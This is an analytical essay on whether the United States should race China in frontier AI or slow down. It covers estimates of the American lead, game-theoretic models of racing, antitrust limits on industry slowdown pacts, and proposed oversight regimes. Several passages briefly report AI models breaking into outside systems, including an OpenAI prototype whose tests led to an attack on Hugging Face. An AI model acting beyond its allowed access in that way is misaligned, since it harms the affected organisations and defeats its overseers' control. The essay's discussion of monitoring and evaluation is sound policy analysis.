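The United States has twice hurried to match a rival that turned out to be far behind. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt warning that a new kind of extremely powerful bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on it. The fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission only months earlier and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. That fear helped bring about the Manhattan Project. But by 1942 German officials had concluded that they could not build a bomb in time to affect the war, and their research program remained small.

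In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing how little progress the Germans had made toward an atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project continued at full speed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when it became clear that there was no German bomb, but almost everyone else stayed. Nine months after the discovery, the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan.

The second mistake followed the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957. American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the idea by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, produced some of the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential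 campaign.

By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably four. The United States was well ahead, yet it still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Many historians think Soviet weakness in long-range missiles was one reason Khrushchev sent shorter-range ones to Cuba in 1962, which brought the two countries close to nuclear war.

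Both cases are reasons not to take the second premise on trust. A rival's boasts were misleading, an organisation with something to gain exaggerated the threat, and the American programme continued after the reason for it had gone. The atomic bomb also raises doubts about the first premise, because a monopoly on it gave the United States less of an advantage than one might have expected. The United States was the only country with the bomb from 1945 to 1949, but this did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its hold on eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin. America had few bombs at first and no wish to start another war.

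However, these cases are well known because the fears were wrong, so they don't show how often such fears are wrong. American intelligence has also underestimated a rival. In the summer of 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one that August, with help from spies. And if Germany had been ahead in 1942, the decision to hurry would now look wise. Better information corrected the errors of 1944 and 1961. Finding out what Chinese developers are doing would be useful whichever side is right, but it is easier to count missiles from satellite images than to tell from them what a data centre is training.

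### Would oversight cost America its lead?

American officials say oversight would endanger the country's lead in AI, but they are confident about that lead. Bessent said in May 2026 that China was "trailing substantially", according to IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*. After meeting Xi Jinping in September, Trump put the lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", but said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates the lead at six to seven months, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, emphasises a ninefold advantage in computing power. Both conclude that the United States could probably slow down somewhat and stay ahead.

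The third premise is plausible for a long pause but implausible for inspection. An embedded evaluator who reads training records and reports incidents need not delay anything. A 30-day government test of a finished model delays its public release by up to 30 days, but the company can keep using the model internally. A pause of several years that bound only American companies could certainly lose a one-year lead. Johnson and Trump both accept some guardrails, which suggests that they don't think the premise holds for every rule either.

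Trump's warning about 50 sets of state rules is a better version of the premise, because small delays can add up. A cautious government might also want to keep some of its lead in reserve, since it can't be sure how large the lead is. But the lead makes people safer only if the government eventually uses it. Aschenbrenner wanted America ahead so that it could slow down at the critical moment, and Amodei would slow down by as much as the lead allows. Trump treats the whole lead as something to preserve. Rendall and colleagues doubt that an administration with so little interest in alignment would ever use its lead to slow down, as Aschenbrenner intended.

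### How bad would falling behind have to be?

Even if the first three premises are true, racing makes sense only if it prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing raises the chance that people lose control of AI by 5 percentage points and lowers the chance that China overtakes America by 20. Racing then makes sense only if falling behind is more than a quarter as bad as losing control, because 20 times the harm of falling behind must exceed 5 times the harm of losing control.

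The answer changes with assumptions about China:

| Assumption | Added chance of losing control | Reduction in the chance that China overtakes | How bad falling behind must be, compared with losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 5 points | 20 points | 25% |
| A Chinese project would be less careful | 3 points | 20 points | 15% |
| China speeds up in response | 5 points | 10 points | 50% |
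| China speeds up and takes more risks | 8 points | 5 points | 160% |

The second row represents Amodei's point about Chinese carelessness. If a leading Chinese project were 10 points more likely to lose control than a leading American one, a 20-point greater chance of Chinese leadership would add 2 points of danger. Racing would avoid those 2 points, leaving a net addition of 3. The last two rows represent the security dilemma. If China responds strongly enough, America takes on more danger and gains hardly any safety from China, so racing would be worthwhile only if falling behind were worse than losing control.

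Some people think falling behind could be nearly that bad. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red". They fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than lag behind a rival. The best argument for accepting that risk is that AI could give a dictatorship such good surveillance and propaganda that nobody could ever overthrow it.

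But falling behind would not necessarily lead to permanent dictatorship. If it had a one-in-five chance of doing so and otherwise did little harm, it would on average be only a fifth as bad as permanent dictatorship. Racing would then fail the test in the basic example even for someone who considered permanent dictatorship as bad as human extinction. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American victory would not remove the danger of dictatorship either, because a monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator in America.

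Trump avoids this comparison by denying that racing adds any danger. If the fear of losing control is a hoax, the added risk is zero, and racing is right even if falling behind would do little harm. After the break-in at Hugging Face, zero is a poor estimate, though one incident does not establish the 5 points in the example. Amodei and Trump can agree about China and still disagree about whether to slow down, because they judge this risk differently.

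### A model of two countries

Roussel and colleagues, at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, put these considerations into a formal model. Two countries each choose once whether to race or to pause. A country that races has a better chance of being first to superintelligence, but if it wins there is a 15% chance that it loses control, which is a catastrophe for both. A country that pauses takes every precaution. The outcome depends on four quantities:

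- The capability gap is how far the leading country is ahead at the start.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where it doesn't matter who wins safely, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of losing control, C, measures how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good a safe victory is. At 3, it is three times as bad as victory is good.
- Technological uncertainty is doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence and how much capability it would take. The more uncertain the technology, the less a lead guarantees victory.

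The model has four possible outcomes. In "Preemption", both countries race. In "Trust", each would pause if it were sure the other would too, as in an assurance game. In "Safe Harmony", both pause. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the lagging country races to overtake it.

For two countries that start level, the formulas in the paper give these limits on C:

| Winner's advantage | Technological uncertainty | Both race if C is below | Trust decides if C is between | Both pause if C is above |
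|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 and 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 5.9 | 5.9 |

Restraint is easier when there is less to win and when nobody is sure that racing will work. Anyone who agrees with Bessent that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead is in effect setting W at 1. If that person also thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as losing control, C is 0, and two evenly matched countries will race.

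The results change when one country is ahead. If W is 1, uncertainty is 0.1, and the lead equals what a country gains by racing while the other pauses, both countries race when C is below 2.6 and both pause when it is above 3.2. Between those values, only the country behind races. If the lead is twice as large, the leader always pauses, while the country behind races until C reaches 3.9 because it has so little chance of winning safely that even a reckless attempt is worth making.

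Aditya Sinha used the model in The New Indian Express to criticise Amodei's plan, which combines an American slowdown with tighter export controls. Sinha argued that a country in China's position will stop racing when it takes the catastrophe more seriously, and that taking away its chips won't persuade it. The formulas support this, because a larger lead makes the country behind less willing to pause. But export controls can still reduce the danger by extending the lead. In the example, doubling the lead cuts the chance that the country behind overtakes a pausing leader from 50% to 18%.

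The model has serious weaknesses. If both countries "pause", one of them still builds superintelligence, with no risk, so the results apply more to careful development than to a moratorium. Roussel and colleagues chose the figure of 15% after looking at surveys, in which the median forecast for human extinction is often around 5%. They also assume that both governments agree on how bad a catastrophe would be, and that neither can observe the other and respond. Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

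Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see losing control as more harmful, and cite the AI safety institutes that several countries founded in 2023 and 2024. Trump's "hoax" post, four months after the paper appeared, shows that governments can also come to see it as less harmful.

Still, the model offers an answer to Trump even if he fears AI no more than he fears China. Suppose that a Chinese victory and a loss of control are equally bad, that China is racing, and that America has the larger of the two leads in the example. America's chance of a safe victory is then 81.8% if it pauses and 81.0% if it races. Racing makes America more likely to win but also more likely to lose control of its AI, so with a lead that large it has nothing to gain by racing.

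## How large the American lead is and what slowing down would cost

How long the United States could slow down before China overtook it depends on the size of its lead. Estimates of that lead in 2026 ranged from a couple of weeks to two years, and the people making them were often measuring different things. A lead can be a difference in test scores, the time a rival needs to match a model, an advantage in computing power, or wider use of AI in the economy. It may or may not include unreleased models.

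### Why test scores make the gap look small

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% in March and described it as "effectively closed", as quoted in Business Today (2026). In October the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence reported a 3% gap on the LiveBench tests, down from 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*.

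A small percentage difference in test scores can mean a model is months behind. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index that adjusts for each test's difficulty. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on it and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145, a difference of less than 6%. But the best models had been gaining about 14 points a year, so the 9-point gap equaled more than seven months of progress. Percentages mean even less on a chess-style rating scale such as Arena's, because its zero point is arbitrary.

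Estimates in months agree more closely. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, Epoch AI estimates that GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August, was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

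### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which entered the testing firm Artificial Analysis' ranking in third place. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the next day. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", which, in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's summary, put the gap at a couple of weeks. By mid-September, newer American models had pushed Kimi K3 down to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

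The blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on Artificial Analysis's index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's. Artificial Analysis's index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, which suit Kimi K3. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 still scored below an American model released seven months earlier.

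Kimi K3 was also much weaker than the best models at hacking, the ability that had alarmed Washington about Mythos. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American testing bodies, gave models 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The best models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best models. Both tests used small samples.

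All these delays measure how long ago an American model first reached the level Chinese models have now. Anyone planning a slowdown also needs to know how long China will take to reach the level America has now. When an American company releases a much better model, this second delay immediately jumps, while the first hardly changes. From the trends in July, scaling01 expected the fastest Chinese companies to match Mythos Preview nearly nine months after its announcement. The slower trend for Chinese models as a whole gave 11 months.

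Counting unreleased models makes the lead longer. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, and Chinese companies tend to release their models sooner. ChinaTalk adds two months for this, which would raise Epoch AI's average lead from seven months to nine.

By late November the American lead looked larger again. Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47. In August *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* had reported 60 for both GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, three points behind Claude Opus 5. Artificial Analysis changed its tests in the meantime, which explains some of the increase in the gap. The rest fits a pattern in which American companies pull ahead and Chinese companies close most of the gap before the next American advance.

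Trump's claim that the lead is a year or more exceeds nearly all of these estimates. CBS News reports that he added, "Some people say two years." 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes his former adviser David Sacks as putting the lead at six to nine months. Trump could still be right if the models American companies are withholding are several months more advanced than ChinaTalk assumes, but nobody has published evidence of that.

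### Computing power and use in the economy

America's advantage in computing power is far larger than its lead in models. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank whose work ChinaTalk uses, estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Each step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power used for the last one, so the institute converts this advantage into a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen times is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount of time, it adds a little over three months.

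China publishes more of the leading papers and is ahead in the use of robots, while the United States has far more private investment, according to a summary of the AI Index by Caixin Global (2026). American companies still make most of the sales of AI models. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

These strengths matter for prosperity and perhaps for war. But in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that people wrongly treat them as reasons America cannot slow down at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it cannot use the extra power to build better models without more advanced chips, which an American slowdown would not supply.

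### How much delay a lead can buy

If American developers are 12 months ahead and drop to half speed while Chinese developers continue at full speed, the gap shrinks by half a month every month and closes after 24 months. In that time the Americans make 12 months of progress instead of 24, a delay of 12 months. If they start only four months ahead, the gap closes after eight months and the delay is four months.

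A country that is L months ahead and slows to a fraction s of full speed is level with its rival after L/(1 − s) months. By then it has delayed its own progress by L months, at any reduced speed. Stopping completely uses up a 12-month lead in one year, and slowing to 90% of full speed uses it up in ten. A government can therefore choose when to take the delay, but slowing down more does not lengthen it. Amodei's limit on how far democracies can slow down is based on this arithmetic.

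The rival might also speed up. AI companies within each country compete for chips, and in an older analysis, the AI Futures Project estimated that DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's advanced computing power. If China pooled its chips in a single project and progressed 25% faster as a result, the 12-month lead in the example would last 16 months instead of 24, and the delay would fall to eight months.

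### If China slows down when America does

Chinese developers owe part of their progress to the work of others. They distil American models, rent or smuggle American chips, and buy training materials at lower prices once the materials are a few months old. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore propose asking how large the gap would be if America slowed down.

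Let L be the American lead in months and c the share of China's speed that depends on America's. If America slows to a fraction s of full speed, China slows to 1 − c(1 − s) of its own and catches up after L/((1 − c)(1 − s)) months. By then, the slowdown has delayed American progress by L/(1 − c) months, compared with L months if China's speed did not depend on America's. The table shows the results when America drops to half speed.

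| American lead | Share of China's speed that depends on America's | Level after | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | None | 8 months | 4 months |
| 4 months | Half | 16 months | 8 months |
| 7 months | None | 14 months | 7 months |
| 7 months | Half | 28 months | 14 months |
| 12 months | None | 24 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | Half | 48 months | 24 months |

The Institute for Progress estimates that China's chip shortage should leave it 13 months behind the United States, but that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. ChinaTalk concludes that China is six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind without American progress to follow. If China would be 13.5 months behind on its own, the United States could progress at half speed and stay ahead for 27 months.

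In his September essay, Amodei asks for "an extra year or two" to work on alignment. A seven-month lead is too short to allow even one extra year. A lead of 13 or 14 months would be just long enough for one, if the estimate of copying is right.

The evidence that China depends on copying American AI is decent but thin. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. A small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it was trained on 800,000 examples from a stronger model, a technique called distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. But the stronger model was also DeepSeek's, so the result shows that distillation works but not how much China relies on American models.

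Beren (2026), whose own company Zyphra also distils, is more sceptical. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* says developers mostly use the copied material to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which produces the larger gains. It adds that Chinese companies could pay human experts to write similar material, and copy mainly because it is cheaper. If so, losing access to American models would set them back less than 6.5 months, and an American slowdown would slow them less.

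Copying has limits for the follower too. Epoch AI points out that even a company that immediately understood a rival's new methods might need three months to train a model with them, while the rival kept advancing. A follower also cannot copy an ability the leader lacks, so China would have to develop any such ability itself.

How much of their lead American companies would lose also depends on how they slow down. At three months per doubling, halving the computing power they use for research would cause a one-time loss of about three months. If they kept building at full speed but held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have nothing new to copy for six months. ChinaTalk expects such a delay to preserve the true gap or even widen it. But the delay would not give alignment researchers more time before stronger models existed, because the companies would still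 be building them just as fast.

These calculations assume that every month of progress is worth the same. Mowshowitz writes of Kimi K3's delay that "the months are denser now" (*On Kimi K3*). If AI is speeding up AI research, Chinese developers will get the same boost when their models reach that level, and could then close the gap faster than the table suggests.

### Slowing down while holding the lead

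Amodei wants to slow AI development while protecting the American lead. He supports tighter limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against model theft, and action against distillation, according to The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Congress has considered three bills on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of confirming their location, which would help expose smuggling. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can block arms sales, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026. The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to adopt American limits on chipmaking equipment. By May, lawmakers in both chambers were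 also advancing measures against distillation, according to Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026).

Chip controls seem to keep Chinese hardware behind. Feith (2026), who supports the controls, told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. After the Commerce Department tightened its rules this autumn on renting computing power to Chinese companies, Reuters reported that Z.ai had delayed its releases for lack of chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

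It is harder to show that the controls keep Chinese *models* behind. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence thinks the shrinking gap on LiveBench casts doubt on the controls, since Chinese companies are learning to get more from the hardware they have. But a gap in scores is a poor measure of delay, and nobody knows how close China would be with all the chips it wanted. The controls have also been far from complete, since Chinese companies rented chips they could not buy and Washington allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200.

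Anthropic says its newest defences have so far cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. The defences might cost the company 5 to 7% of its revenue, Hindustan Times reports, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. A model's reasoning is fairly easy to hide, but when the model works as a programming agent on a customer's computer, the customer can still see and record each action it takes.

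Hindustan Times compares Chinese developers to a water-skier behind an American speedboat. If America stops the copying, they fall further behind, but they no longer slow down when America does. In the example where China's unaided progress is 13.5 months behind, an America at half speed stays ahead for about 27 months whether or not it stops the copying. Stopping it still has some value because it keeps China further behind during that time. In the British and American tests, the safeguards on the Chinese model Kimi K3 did not prevent it from attempting cyberattacks, and anyone can download the model.

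Chip controls are more useful for gaining time, because they slow China's independent progress. Security against theft may matter most, since a thief who copied the weights of America's best model could erase the whole lead at once.

### Whether controls put an agreement out of reach

Chinese commentators saw Amodei's plan as an attempt to contain China. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, quoted experts who thought Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to hold China back. One of them, Ma Jihua, said companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Beijing called the plan a "Cold War playbook".

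The objection has merit because a request to slow down together is hard to believe when it comes with measures that slow only one side. In Roussel and colleagues' two-country model, a larger lead also made the country behind less willing to pause. But China would also have little reason to accept limits if it expected to overtake the United States, and the United States could offer to relax chip controls as part of a bargain. That offer would be credible only if American officials were prepared to see the lead shrink.

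People in Washington told Qian that stricter controls would make them more comfortable with slowing down, but nobody could say clearly how large a lead would be enough. Qian doubts that they would ever be comfortable. A government could settle this beforehand by deciding the minimum lead it wants to keep. If it had a nine-month lead and wanted to keep three months, it could give up six months by slowing down.

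## Rules for every company, and the charge of regulatory capture

A government that decides to use up some of its lead still has to get its own companies to slow down together. Each company hesitates because a single developer that refused could take customers from all the others. Under a rule that binds every company, none of them would lose customers for being careful.

The invented race between two companies roughly shows how strong such a rule must be. Suppose each company expects to lose 0.5 from a disaster if one of them races. A company then gets 3.5 by racing alone and 3 if both pace, so a fine of more than 0.5 stops it from racing against a rival that paces. If the fine is above 0.75, the company does better to pace even when its rival races, so neither has to trust the other. A fine above 1 deters even a company that sees no danger. These fines are enough only if the regulator catches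 every offender. If it catches half of them, it must double the fines.

### Why a pact between companies may be illegal

A pact among the companies would be the quickest way to bind them all, but American law restricts most pacts between competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. As the law firm Holland & Knight explains in *AI Pacing Agreements*, courts judge most joint projects by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat some agreements, such as fixing prices or restricting output, as illegal whatever the justification. A promise by rivals to improve their products more slowly looks a lot like an agreement to restrict output.

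Safety is a weak defence for an agreement that restricts competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose code of ethics forbade members to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the engineers could not defend their agreement by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

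Companies have more freedom to cooperate if their agreements don't cover the speed of development. Holland & Knight contrasts a joint promise to slow down with a plan to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. Joint testing and shared warnings are also easier to defend under antitrust law. But Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that fear of an antitrust case might deter companies even from clearly beneficial cooperation.

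On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed an antitrust suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They want to represent all the companies' paying American subscribers, and are asking for triple damages and an injunction. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they have no leaked emails or secret witnesses and rely almost entirely on executives' public statements. Amodei proposed a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed the same day. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's remark that the companies would need an antitrust waiver as a sign that he knew the plan was legally risky.

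The plaintiffs object to a joint decision that gives subscribers less for their money. They do not claim that the safety worries are fake, and, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they do not mind if a company slows down by itself. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes them as writing that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The Supreme Court took much the same position in the engineers' case in 1978.

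The plaintiffs will find it harder to prove that an agreement exists. Four executives endorsed the same idea in public, but they had not settled how much anyone would slow down or what would happen to a company that didn't. The plaintiffs also accept that the companies are free to lobby for a law that slows them all. But even a weak case can lead a company's lawyers to forbid further talks with competitors about slowing down.

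### Do the companies need a waiver?

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then disclosed that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He compared this to how airlines help each other with safety, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

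Current and former antitrust officials have mostly agreed that the companies don't need an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an exemption and new regulations at the same time (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, offered to meet with any frontier developer that has a concern.

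Woodward alluded to a 2014 statement in which the two agencies reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyber threats. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, that statement covers information such as the signatures of known attacks, but it doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. So Altman is right that OpenAI can warn its competitors about a dangerous behaviour without a waiver, and Amodei is right that an agreement on speed would need government help.

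A bill from senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would protect companies that share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to copy their models. The bill would make it safer for companies to send warnings, but it would not go as far as letting them agree on how fast to develop AI.

In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked its contributors in November whether the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate new capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection. It also raised the possibility of clearer guidance from the antitrust agencies, and Mondaq mentions reports that the Justice Department is considering this. Guidance tells companies how the agencies intend to enforce the law, but unlike an exemption, it cannot stop private plaintiffs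 such as the four subscribers from suing.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, eleven days after the subscribers sued, Trump gathered technology executives at the White House to announce a voluntary agreement on safety. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The text fits on one page and calls for four layers of control:

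- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and gets problems fixed.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company checks it again.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

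Nobody can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, which might later become law. Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not say who would sit on it or what it could do.

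Several executives attended but did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's missing signature matters most because the company develops its own frontier models. A voluntary rule doesn't cover companies that decline to sign, a gap that a binding rule should close.

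Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety. Basu also noted that the New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. An internal team is useful only if somebody has to act on what it finds, and under the accord the company's own managers and directors still decide whether to act.

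Trump's signature probably doesn't protect the companies from antitrust suits either. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support its price. The companies said government officials had known and approved, but the Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had never authorised the purchases. Meetings to improve safety tests carry little legal risk, but the signatories could not safely use them to agree on how fast to develop AI.

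### Amodei's two plans

A law avoids the antitrust problem because each company is obeying the state rather than making an agreement with its competitors. It also applies to companies that would never sign a pact. Amodei's September plan, which combined law with voluntary cooperation, had three steps: outside evaluators inside every frontier company, common safety standards and limits on speed within democracies, and talks with authoritarian governments. Anthropic promised to take the first step by itself.

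Holland & Knight suggests that a common standard might require a model that could break into software at a certain rate to pass specified alignment tests before its developer could improve or release it. Amodei also raised the possibility of limiting the computing power used in training, or the use of AI to improve AI.

On 30 November Amodei set out five principles for a federal law. By then he was more insistent about the need for compulsion, writing that "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the principles, which would apply only to frontier companies:

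1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they release it. They also report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for biological, cyber and national security risks and for loss of control. Regulators can block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
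3. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators access close to an employee's.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. Safety work is exempt, and a qualified agency can extend the wait.
5. Regulators block the training or deployment of models that cross certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

Amodei compares this kind of regulation to inspecting aircraft, as he did when Anthropic published an earlier framework that The Decoder described. Unlike Trump's June executive order, the principles would have covered OpenAI's unreleased prototype. Regulators could have demanded a risk assessment before OpenAI used the prototype and stopped the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

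The thresholds are the vaguest part of the proposal. Amodei prefers them to caps on computing power, but he proposes no values and would leave the choice to a qualified agency. A threshold set too high would not slow any company for years, while one set too low would amount to a pause, which he opposes.

The waiting period is more precise, and its effect grows as AI takes over more of the research. Suppose a company needs 180 days to develop its next model with its existing tools, and that its newest model would speed up the work. During the wait, the company carries on at the old speed. The next model then takes this long:

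| Effect of the newest model on research speed | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles it | 90 days | 97 days | 120 days | 135 days |
| Multiplies it by ten | 18 days | 31 days | 72 days | 99 days |

If AI doubles the speed of research, a 90-day wait makes the next model take 50% longer. If AI makes research ten times as fast, the same wait makes the next model take more than five times as long. The rule therefore slows development only a little now and would slow it most in the runaway case that worries the employees who signed the July petition. It would also give human researchers time to study each new model, as Mynavi News notes in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out would have a much smaller effect.

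A company could try to avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps, so that no model was "much more capable" than the one before. To prevent this, regulators would have to compare each model with the last one that had gone through the full waiting period, rather than with its immediate predecessor.

Some of Amodei's critics think the plan is far too weak. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligence, replied, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." But Common Dreams, in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, judged the plan more detailed than anything from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI.

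### What the other chief executives want

Altman and Brockman published their proposal on the same day as Amodei's. They want limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Society could relax these limits as safeguards improve and people's own abilities grow. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes them as saying that shared standards would keep "those who exercise greater caution" from being at a competitive disadvantage.

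They suggest using perplexity alongside other tests to set the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next. It has the advantage of being a single number, but companies would have to measure it on the same text, which none had used in training. It also may not reflect abilities that a model gains later through reinforcement learning. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI will publish its own progress on perplexity even though the figures are commercially sensitive. Publishing them would help rivals see OpenAI's progress, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model such visibility is a condition for restraint.

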